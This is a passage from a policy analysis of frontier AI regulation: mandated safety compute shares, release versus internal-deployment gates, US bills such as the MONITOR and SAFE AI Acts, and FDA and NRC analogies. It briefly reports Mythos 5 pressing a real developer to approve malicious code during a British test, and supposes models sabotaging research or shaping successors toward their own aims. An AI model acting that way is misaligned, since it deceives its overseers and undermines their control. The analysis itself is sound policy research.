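The analysis so far assumes that the developer follows the rule without reacting to its rivals. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard* models three developers competing to reach the endpoint. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys the prospects of all three. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that each developer chooses to put 50 percent of its compute into capability research when safety receives 5 percent.

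Requiring more safety research makes these developers race faster, because extra safety work makes speed less dangerous and gives each developer less reason to hold back. They raise capability research to 58.9 percent of compute with a 10 percent safety share, and to 75 percent with a 25 percent share, which leaves nothing for customers. By Gan's date formula, the endpoint then arrives after 15.8 months, about two months earlier than without the rule. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the extra safety work reduces the risk more than the faster race increases it.

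This is an extreme case because Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the developers' goals. Real developers need that revenue to buy chips and could not cut off all their customers for long. But the case still shows that a minimum share for safety does not guarantee slower research. A government that wanted a delay would also have to limit capability research, either directly or through a minimum share for customers like the one Lifland and colleagues suggest.

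*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms without customers that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, so putting more into safety slows it down. This fits a start-up that already devotes almost all its compute to capability research. Gan's model of one developer is a better guide to a large company that can take chips away from serving customers.

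The two approaches also differ on what happens when one developer slows down voluntarily. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three follow the same rule.

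Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AI development but does not always make it more dangerous. When there are only a few firms, the extra resources can reduce risk by leaving more for safety work. Limiting the total number of chips could therefore slow a concentrated industry while making it more dangerous. A safety share avoids that problem because it changes only how developers use their chips, not the total number.

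## Would a mandate hold back the frontier or only public release?

An experimental drug is of little use to its maker until the FDA approves it. The company cannot sell it, almost nobody takes it outside trials, and it doesn't help chemists find the next drug. But an AI developer can use a new model as soon as training ends, to write code and run experiments for the model's successor. A developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment.

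Requiring approval before release offers less protection in AI than in medicine. It keeps an unsafe drug away from nearly everyone, but a developer can still use an unreleased AI model to build a more capable one.

### How much research the models already do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of the code while the engineer directed and reviewed it. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also estimated in a September post that Claude, under human supervision,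 led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Research does not increase in proportion to the amount of code written. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, inferred from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the inference, which assumes that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025. Even a true doubling of output per researcher would not double progress if experiments had to wait for chips.

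METR later tried to measure progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI.

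The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't properly check the conclusion. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

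Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version stated this less confidently, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

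These figures cover help from all of Anthropic's models, including ones that customers can use, so they don't show how much the unreleased ones contribute. But a release gate would not prevent this kind of help, because Anthropic could have run the same models on its own chips, for the same research, without selling any of them.

### Three places to put a gate

A gate before release controls who outside the company can use a model. It is suited to dangers from users, such as criminals looking for software flaws. It doesn't prevent a model from causing harm while its developer is still testing it, or limit research that the model speeds up.

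A requirement to test a model before internal use would stop both the research and the sale until testing was complete. Lawmakers would have to define when use begins, because engineers can put a partly trained model to work before training ends. They would also have to decide who may use the model in the meantime. Safety researchers need access to test it, and a strict rule could keep them from using the most capable assistant available. The tests would still carry some danger. During a British security test, Mythos 5 pressed a real developer to approve malicious code.

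The earliest gate would require permission before training. Without permission the model is never trained, so nobody can steal it, misuse it or have it do research. But officials would have no model to test, so they would have to judge from the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of earlier models, much as the NRC judges a reactor from its design before construction. Research into better training methods could also continue while the application was pending.

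Each of these gates needs officials who can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that one proposed gate would be only as binding as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, allows. A gate before internal use would probably give CAISI more to examine than a gate before release, because developers also use models they never release.

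### The proposals in Washington

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in at what point they would stop a developer.

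Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations carrying out the checks. This is the closest of the three to drug approval. It also has the weakness of a release gate, since a developer could keep using the model while waiting for approval.

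Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That describes the practice fairly, but not the law. The June order set up a voluntary framework, although officials pressed OpenAI to limit a release that month. The White House's new AI task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. MONITOR would replace pressure with a legal duty, which would give developers a clearer rule and officials a stronger veto, but the check would still come at release.

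Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version includes an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Because the order would restrict the model rather than its release, it could in principle cover internal use. But officials could use this power only after noticing the danger, which is harder when the model is running inside a company.

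The draft SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into AI companies' internal work. Government evaluators would work within the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could also require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' summary from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

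Apart from the emergency power, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which is as long as the entire takeoff period in Gan's baseline. If Anthropic kept up the 1.9-fold pace that METR estimates, it would make about as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in 34 months at its old rate.

In a framework published in June, Anthropic asks Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz reports that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it by comparing AI with cars, aircraft and medicines. One of the four risks the framework lists is AI-accelerated AI development, which happens mostly inside companies. A power to block deployments would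 address that risk only if deployment included internal use.

Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

| Proposal | Where officials could step in | Effect on research inside the company |
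|---|---|---|
| Current federal practice | Before release, mostly by pressure | Little |
| MONITOR Act | Before release, by licence | Little |
| FRONTIER Act | When they find a model dangerous | Depends on whether orders cover internal use |
| Anthropic's June framework | Before or during deployment | Depends on what counts as deployment |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Before internal use and before release, and through limits on growth or inputs | Direct |

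Two other efforts show that the debate still centres on release. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop later models inside companies. This would give officials better information but no new way to slow the work.

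### Improvements that wait for a training run

Lifland argues that requiring official approval before large training runs would be a poor way to hold back the frontier if researchers could keep improving their software in the meantime. They would find better training methods but couldn't use them at full scale until officials approved a run. The developer would then apply all the improvements at once, and capabilities could jump. Lifland calls this backlog a software overhang. Thieves could also take the methods before the developer used them.

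Suppose that every six months a developer doubles its number of chips and better software doubles what it can get from each one. Its largest possible training run then becomes 16 times as powerful each year. Now suppose a government bans large runs for one year.

If research continues at full speed, the developer ends the year with four times as many chips and software that is four times as efficient, so its first run after the ban is 16 times as powerful as its last run before the ban. The developer reaches the level it would have reached without the ban, but in one step.

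If the ban also stops software research, the first run is only four times as powerful, and the developer then stays about six months behind its old path. Even this delay is half the length of the ban, because chips keep accumulating while software research is stopped. Forethought described this danger in a US-China pause.

Lifland's argument is weakest in assuming that research would continue at full speed. Researchers often need a large run to find out whether a method that works on small models still works on big ones. They also increasingly rely on the newest models for help, so a halt in new models would limit their productivity. If software improved only half as fast during the ban, doubling once instead of twice, the first run would be eight times as powerful and the lasting delay would be three months.

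However, a ban on large runs could speed up some of the work that fills the store, because developers would have the chips reserved for those runs available for small experiments. In Gan's model, doubling the compute for research raises the pace of research by about 41 percent.

METR's assessment gives Lifland some support. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a rule that limited only the size of training runs would miss much of what has changed. But Anthropic was training new models throughout that period, and nobody knows how well its researchers would have done without them. No government has stopped frontier training long enough to see whether a burst follows. The argument gives a convincing reason to expect that a ban would delay progress by less time than it lasts, but a weaker reason to expect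 a sudden jump.

An agency could make the jump more gradual by approving training runs of increasing size. It would then control how fast capabilities grow, as the SAFE AI Act draft would allow, and would need to measure those capabilities. Lifland prefers to slow the research directly by capping the compute developers use for it.

### Research with older models

The AI Futures Project has another way to slow research without stopping training. Lifland and colleagues would make a company wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research. The company could still sell the model to the public immediately. A release gate does almost the reverse, keeping the newest model from customers but leaving it available to researchers.

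They expect the rule to lengthen the takeoff period. It would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. By the time a company used a model in its research, outsiders might have used it for months and noticed its faults.

Gan does not analyse a nine-month rule, but the same equation gives a rough estimate of its effect. In the baseline, research productivity rises tenfold as models improve. Under the rule, it would depend on the best model from nine months earlier. This calculation assumes that productivity rises by the same proportion with each equal step in capability and stays at its starting level for the first nine months.

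On those assumptions, the restricted developer has covered about 44 percent of the capability scale in month 18, when a full-speed developer finishes. The restricted developer finishes after about 25 months. This seven-month delay is close to the one in Larsen and Dean's example of pacing, which cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute. The nine-month rule would cause a similar delay without reallocating any compute.

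The rule would also tighten as research sped up. At METR's estimate of the current pace, a nine-month-old model is about as far behind as a 17-month-old model was in 2024 and 2025. A fixed share of compute would not tighten in this way, because it limits how many chips go to capability research but not how much each chip achieves with a better model running the research.

Enforcement would be difficult. A company might keep training an old model and claim that its nine months had begun long ago, so lawmakers would have to decide which updates start a new nine-month period. Lifland points out that a company could also give research tasks to its newest model through the service it sells to customers and use the results internally, or it could use a rival's newest model. Auditors would need to trace the use of every chip and distinguish research from ordinary customer work.

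### Lost sales and the next model

A release gate can still slow the frontier indirectly. Developers pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, and they learn where a model fails from how customers use it. If a company cannot release its best model, it has less money and less information for building the next one. The drug industry's experience carries over best here, because delay and refusal discourage drug research largely by reducing what a company expects to earn.

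Revenue has been growing fast enough for a delay to matter. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026. Todd notes that higher revenue also gives companies more money to spend on compute.

Suppose all of that growth depends on new models, and a gate delays every release by three months. At eightfold annual growth, revenue at any time would be about 41 percent lower than without the gate. If the developer's compute fell by the same proportion, its research would slow by about 23 percent in Gan's model. A gate that did not restrict internal use would then slow research about as much as a safety share that cut capability research from 50 to 30 percent of compute.

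A three-month gate could do little more than that, and its real effect would probably be much smaller at first. Developers sign contracts for chips years ahead and can raise money from investors who expect later sales. Their older models also stay on the market, and some revenue growth comes from customers new to AI.

In the short run, a release gate could even speed up research, because the developer could use the chips that would have served the new model for research while it waits. If the delay freed a tenth of all compute and the developer moved it to capability research, that research would rise from 50 to 60 percent of compute in Gan's reference case, and its pace would increase by about 10 percent.

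The length and certainty of the delay therefore matter a lot. A few weeks' wait would cost a developer some sales but hardly change how many chips it had. A year's wait, or a real chance of refusal, could frighten investors and reduce orders for chips. There is little direct evidence on either case. Todd's figures show that revenue is rising quickly, but better models also increase revenue, so the figures can't be used to work out how much research would slow if sales fell. The government's export directive kept two Anthropic models off the market for less than three weeks in June, which was too short to show whether a longer delay would slow research.

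The effect of losing user data is even harder to estimate. A developer with thousands of employees using its model every day would still learn about many of the model's faults in coding and research. It would learn less about how the model handles medical questions, unfamiliar languages or people trying to misuse it.

### When a safety share reaches the frontier

A safety share applies to a company's resources whether or not the company releases anything, so it can affect work that a release gate doesn't cover. Whether it slows that work depends on how lawmakers write the rule.

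The mandated safety share has to cover all the developer's compute, including chips that run unreleased models. If it applied only to the budget for products on sale, a developer could keep its most advanced research outside the rule.

The mandate also has to take chips from capability research rather than from customers, which requires either a cap on that research or a minimum share for customers. The SAFE AI Act draft might already allow such a cap, since CAISI could limit the inputs to frontier development. That power is better suited to capping capability research than to setting a minimum for safety.

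Internal use is also hard to classify. When Claude writes training code or runs an experiment, the chips are doing inference, just as they do when serving customers. A rule that put all inference in one category would let a developer expand automated research while appearing to expand customer service. Lifland avoids this by separating inference for outside customers from compute for AI research. Research done by models inside the company would then count as capability research, unless it was safety work.

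A share that met all these conditions would slow the frontier modestly. By Gan's equation, if Anthropic had cut capability research from 50 to 30 percent of its compute while it was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, it would still have been improving them at almost 1.5 times the old rate.

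## Can approval keep up with models that change every few weeks?

Faster research also means more frequent releases, and under approval regulation each one could need an official decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. That is a new model about every seven weeks. Segreto, in the personal newsletter *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They released 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, when the rate reached one every eight days. Deciding what counts as a flagship takes some judgement, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Releases continued into late November, when Willison (2026), a programmer who tries out new models on a blog, wrote about Google's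 Gemini 4 Neon and the Chinese model GLM 5.4.

Drug and reactor reviews take far longer than the time between AI model releases. Drug approvals took about 14 months in 2002, and the 2025 order on nuclear licensing gives the NRC up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release eight or nine newer models during a 14-month review and eleven during an 18-month one.

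An AI review need not take that long, because officials would not have to work through years of human trials. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong article, called the 90 days in the White House's draft order "more than an entire product cycle". Some industry officials wanted 14 days, fewer than the 30 in the signed order, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

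In practice, the government has moved faster still. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while they approved access customer by customer. The limited preview began on 26 June, and the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Twelve days is short enough to fit between releases, but without a public standard, outsiders can't tell how much officials learned about the model in that time.

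A short review can also end before anyone finds the problem, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the possible gaps in the order's voluntary scheme. Fixing a problem can then take longer than the order's 30 days. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its newest model for six weeks to strengthen its protections against hacking. Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

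### When is a changed model a new product?

Unlike a drug molecule, an AI model can change within days of approval. Some of the most important changes to an AI system also happen outside the model itself.

A developer can replace a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. Ball (2025) reports in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers were already updating weights almost weekly in early 2025. Some updates added announced features, and others were more like bug fixes. Researchers are also working on models that keep learning while people use them, which would leave no fixed version to approve.

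Developers and customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Small changes in fine-tuning can have large effects. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained BERT, an early language model, several times, changing only the random starting values of its final layer. Its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

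Other changes don't alter the weights. A developer can give a model a web browser or the ability to run programs, so a model that could previously only describe a cyberattack can now attempt one. The developer can also let the model use more computation on each answer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason.

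Safeguards also matter in deciding what counts as one product. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An agency that defined a product by its weights would have to treat them as one product, even though Mythos 5 would be much more useful to a criminal.

| Change after approval | Does it alter the weights? | Does it add training compute? |
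|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Yes | Yes, but sometimes little |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Usually little |
| New tools | No | No |
| More computation per answer | No | No |
| Different safeguards | Not necessarily | Little or none |

In the 1980s, the makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. The machine gave some patients massive overdoses of radiation, killing several of them.

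An agency could avoid deciding which changes matter by reviewing all of them. If a developer updated its model every week and each review took 30 days, the agency would have about four reviews open for that developer at any time and would complete 52 a year. Safety fixes would wait too, so customers would keep using a faulty model for a month after the developer had repaired it. Kim calls this conflict between rapid updates and heavy premarket review the "update problem."

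The American order does not solve this problem. Its voluntary scheme applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for these models and decides which ones meet it. A developer therefore cannot tell from public information whether an update will bring its model under the scheme.

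### Why training compute is a poor dividing line

Many AI rules cover models based on how much computation was used to train them. Caputo (2025) explains that this approach is appealing because regulators can track the resources needed for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. The amount of compute also roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. But such rules miss gains that developers make after pretraining, especially by letting models reason for longer.

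Ball and Ramakrishnan give SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, as an example of the problem. The bill would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

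Even training compute is hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data, and whether a run should count twice if it fails and the developer restarts it. They also consider that a large model could discover a more efficient way to build models, and that a powerful successor trained this way with little compute may escape the rule. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can leave out much of their development work if officials count only the final training run.

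Despite these objections, an agency can still use a threshold to identify which developers deserve attention, though not to decide which updates to an approved model need another review.

### Comparing each device with the last one

The FDA has faced this problem with medical software since the 1980s, when it decided to regulate much of it as medical devices. Most moderate-risk devices go through a route called 510(k), which requires only that they be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Kim found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised (96 percent) came through this route. Kim's quarterly figures imply that just under 80 percent of all devices since 2016 did.

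The comparison works reasonably well for a clamp or a catheter, because similar designs usually behave similarly. But two AI models can have the same design and training data and still behave differently. Companies also often compare an AI device with one that contained no AI. Kim traces WRDensity, AI software that interprets images of breast density, back through a line of earlier devices to at least 1991, most of which did not use AI.

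Small differences can also accumulate, a problem known as predicate creep. Suppose an agency let each new AI model score up to 5 percent higher than its predecessor on a test of dangerous ability. After 20 steps, the latest model could score 2.65 times as high as the last fully reviewed model. The agency could prevent this by comparing every update with that reviewed model, but a developer that improved its models quickly would soon need another full review.

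Kim's figures show that the FDA often relies on similarity, but they do not measure how many patients this has harmed. More than three-quarters of AI-enabled devices are for radiology, where doctors usually look at the same images. There is still good reason to want direct tests. Kim cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for reading medical images were less accurate on data from outside their development datasets, and a few lost more than 20 percent of their accuracy. Another study found that manufacturers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3 percent of approved AI devices. Kim suggests moving medical AI to the FDA's drug centre or to a new centre. Either move would bring stricter testing but could make it harder for approval to keep up with updates.

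### Approving changes in advance

Since 2019 the FDA has also developed a way to approve future changes together with the original device. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, the manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, list the plan's three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, how often it will happen and which parts of the device it will affect.
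2. A protocol for making the change, including the data, retraining and tests.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will deal with problems.

Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. It could plan to retrain the software twice a year on images from new scanners, and promise to release only updates that miss no more strokes than the approved version. These updates could go on sale without another review. Each change must keep the device at least as safe and effective as before and stay within its approved use, so the company would need new permission for the software to look for tumours as well.

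An AI agency could borrow this arrangement. A developer might get advance permission for weekly updates as long as its safeguards kept working and its model stayed below agreed scores on tests of hacking and biological knowledge. If seven of its 52 updates in a year exceeded a limit, the agency would do seven full reviews instead of 52, and ordinary fixes could go out at once.

The arrangement would help least with new frontier models, which matter most. They are supposed to do things their predecessors could not, so they would often exceed the limits. They are also used for almost anything, while a stroke detector has one approved use. Sandalow and colleagues note that generative AI is hard to evaluate before sale because it has so many possible uses and its answers vary. The plan would also depend on tests that remain unreliable for the worst harms, as Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for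 approval suggest. Advance approval works well for routine updates, but it would not speed up the review of a much more capable model.

### Approving firms instead of products

In July 2017 the FDA began its Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, under which it would examine how a company designed, tested and monitored its software. A company with a good record would then face shorter reviews of individual products, and perhaps no review of low-risk ones.

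Nine companies volunteered. FDA staff interviewed their engineers, security specialists and managers, and collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, such as complaints, defects and how often it had to withdraw an update. The staff then compared mock reviews with ordinary ones to see whether this information could replace part of the usual application. Each device still had to pass the ordinary review before it could go on sale.

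The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. The agency could not require companies to provide more information than the law already required. It also limited the pilot to nine companies because, under a federal paperwork law, agencies need approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or organisations the same questions.

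The route that the FDA chose for the pilot caused further difficulty because it was meant for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing similar on sale, so few products qualified. When the FDA approves such a device, it also sets rules for the whole type, so later devices that claimed equivalence would have had to follow rules written for the pilot, even if their makers had never taken part. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who warned early on that the FDA lacked the authority to carry out the plan in full, and who later felt vindicated.

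New legislation could have removed those obstacles, but the pilot also exposed a limit that legislation could not fix. The FDA found that assessing the company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were especially valuable for riskier and newer devices. The agency had also not yet worked out how to identify low-risk devices for which assessing the company would be enough.

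The evidence is limited because only a few volunteers took part and the FDA did not set its criteria in advance. It is still a reason not to trust an AI developer's good procedures in place of tests on its models. The newest and riskiest products most needed individual attention, and frontier models are both new and risky.

### Rules that cover the whole developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose another firm-based approach, in which frontier AI rules would apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount, whatever models it made. The company would remain covered if it switched to a new training method, and the rules could cover activities that involve no particular model, such as protecting research secrets or guarding against sabotage by staff. The United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change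 quickly.

Pre-Cert used a company's good practices as a reason to do less testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead use a company's size to decide whom to regulate, and leave open what those companies must do. A law could cover a large developer and still require it to test every important model. The FDA's experience with Pre-Cert does not count against their proposal, but it would count against a version that replaced product tests with an inspection of the company.

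Ball's own framework comes closer to that version. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse. Certification could cover a company's research practices and all its models, including those it uses only internally. But a certifier that mainly checked procedures might miss a dangerous change in one model, as the FDA feared with devices.

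*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines the two kinds of trigger. It would cover developers that had started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both exempts small companies, but a rich company could also escape coverage if it learned to train powerful models with less compute. ARI acknowledges that compute is an imperfect guide and would have the regulator review the threshold regularly.

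### How a safety share handles constant change

Frequent releases are much less of a problem for a safety share than for approval. The developer must devote the same fraction of its resources to safety whether it releases one model a year or fifty, and nobody has to decide whether an update is a new product. The developer can release a safety fix immediately. The law still has to define which developers it covers, and a spending trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's suits a safety share well because the share already applies to the company as a whole.

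Some problems with counting training compute also become easier. Failed training runs, abandoned experiments and generating synthetic training data all use chips, so they belong in the developer's total whether or not they lead to a model. Officials would still have to sort the work into safety and capability research, but they would not have to assign every chip-hour to a particular model.

The difficulty then becomes timing, because a share is an average over some period, and a developer can meet the average while doing little safety work in the months when it matters most. The table shows how this could happen under a rule that requires 25 percent of each calendar year's compute to go to safety work. Like Gan's model, it assumes that the developer's compute doubles every six months.

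| Period | Total chip-hours | Share for safety | Chip-hours for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, January to June | 100 million | 65% | 65 million |
| Year 1, July to December | 200 million | 5% | 10 million |
| Year 2, January to June | 400 million | 5% | 20 million |
| Year 2, July to December | 800 million | 35% | 280 million |

The developer uses 25 percent of its chip-hours for safety in each year, 75 million of 300 million in the first and 300 million of 1,200 million in the second. But from July of the first year to June of the second, it uses only 5 percent for safety. At OpenAI's recent pace, it would release about seven new models in those twelve months.

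Growing compute makes it easier for a developer to put off safety work. Suppose a developer uses 5 percent of its compute for safety in the first half of a year and must reach 25 percent for the whole year. If its compute stays constant, it needs to use 45 percent in the second half. If its compute doubles every six months, it needs only 35 percent. But the later work can't protect anyone from models that the developer has already built and used.

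Lawmakers could close the gap between calendar years by requiring 25 percent over every twelve-month period, whatever month it starts. The developer could then spend six months at 5 percent only if it spent the six months before at 65 percent and the six months after at 35 percent. That rules out the full year of neglect in the example, but six months is still twice as long as a developer needs to cover the second half of the capability scale in Gan's baseline.

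A quarterly requirement would be stricter. On the same assumptions, a developer could devote 5 percent to safety for the first six weeks of a quarter and catch up with about 42 percent in the next six. Six weeks is nearly as long as the average gap between OpenAI's releases, so the developer could still build one model with little safety work. A monthly requirement would shorten the period of low safety effort to about two weeks.

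Very short periods have drawbacks too. Safety researchers may need many chips for a large experiment one month and few the next, while they study the results. A company facing a monthly deadline might run low-value experiments just to meet its quota. A 25 percent minimum every month would also rule out Gan's better-timed schedule, which concentrates safety work early and later lets the share fall to 5 percent.

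One compromise is a quarterly average with a lower monthly minimum, such as 25 percent over the quarter and at least 15 percent each month. The developer could then shift some safety research between months but could not abandon it just as it finished a new model. The monthly minimum would still limit the early concentration that Gan favours, because the share could not fall to 5 percent.

Another approach is to require extra safety work when something important changes. ARI proposes a similar rule for reporting. Companies would disclose each quarter how far they have automated their AI research, and would report again within four business days of any material change. A safety share could likewise require developers to devote more compute to safety in the weeks before they first use a powerful new model. But the law would then have to define which updates count as a new model, and the safety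 share would lose its main advantage over an approval gate.

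## Could developers avoid the rule by moving, or lose to rivals abroad?

A safety share binds only the developers that a government can reach. People who warn that regulation will drive AI abroad may mean any of several dangers. A company might move its research to a country with weaker rules (regulatory arbitrage). A foreign company might sell its models in the regulated country without following the rule. Or a foreign rival might overtake every company that follows the rule, even if no company moves and the rival sells nothing in the regulated country.

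### Drug trials can move, but the market can't

A company that runs its first human trial in Australia doesn't need the FDA's permission to start. This can save time early on, but to sell the drug in the United States, the company must still win FDA approval with evidence that meets American standards. The FDA has this reach abroad because few drug companies can afford to lose American sales.

Some early drug research has moved abroad. According to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, the FDA says that its process for starting trials is duplicative and time-consuming, and that it has helped push laboratory work and phase 1 trials to China and Australia. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the agency proposed a Clinical Trial Notification Pathway, a faster route for some early studies, depending on their risk. How much of the move the FDA caused is unclear, since companies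 may also go abroad for lower costs or quicker recruitment. But the agency's initial review is fairly light, since it takes 30 days and few trials are put on hold. If that was enough to shift trials, a modest burden can move work that companies can do anywhere.

Companies can also sell abroad first and leave American customers waiting. A RealClearHealth piece cites a review in which 97 percent of AI devices for eye medicine were available in the European Union and only 8 percent in the United States. Both writers have ties to Harrison.ai, a company whose petition for an easier route to market the FDA had rejected. They had a reason to pick striking examples, but the gap is still too large to ignore. An approval requirement gives an agency power over its own market, but patients there may get new products later as a result.

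### Reactors stay where they are

Regulatory arbitrage hardly exists for power stations. A company can avoid the NRC's rules by building its reactor in another country, but it then falls under that country's regulator and, apart from some trade between neighbouring grids, cannot sell the electricity to American customers. A foreign company that wants to build in the United States needs an NRC licence too.

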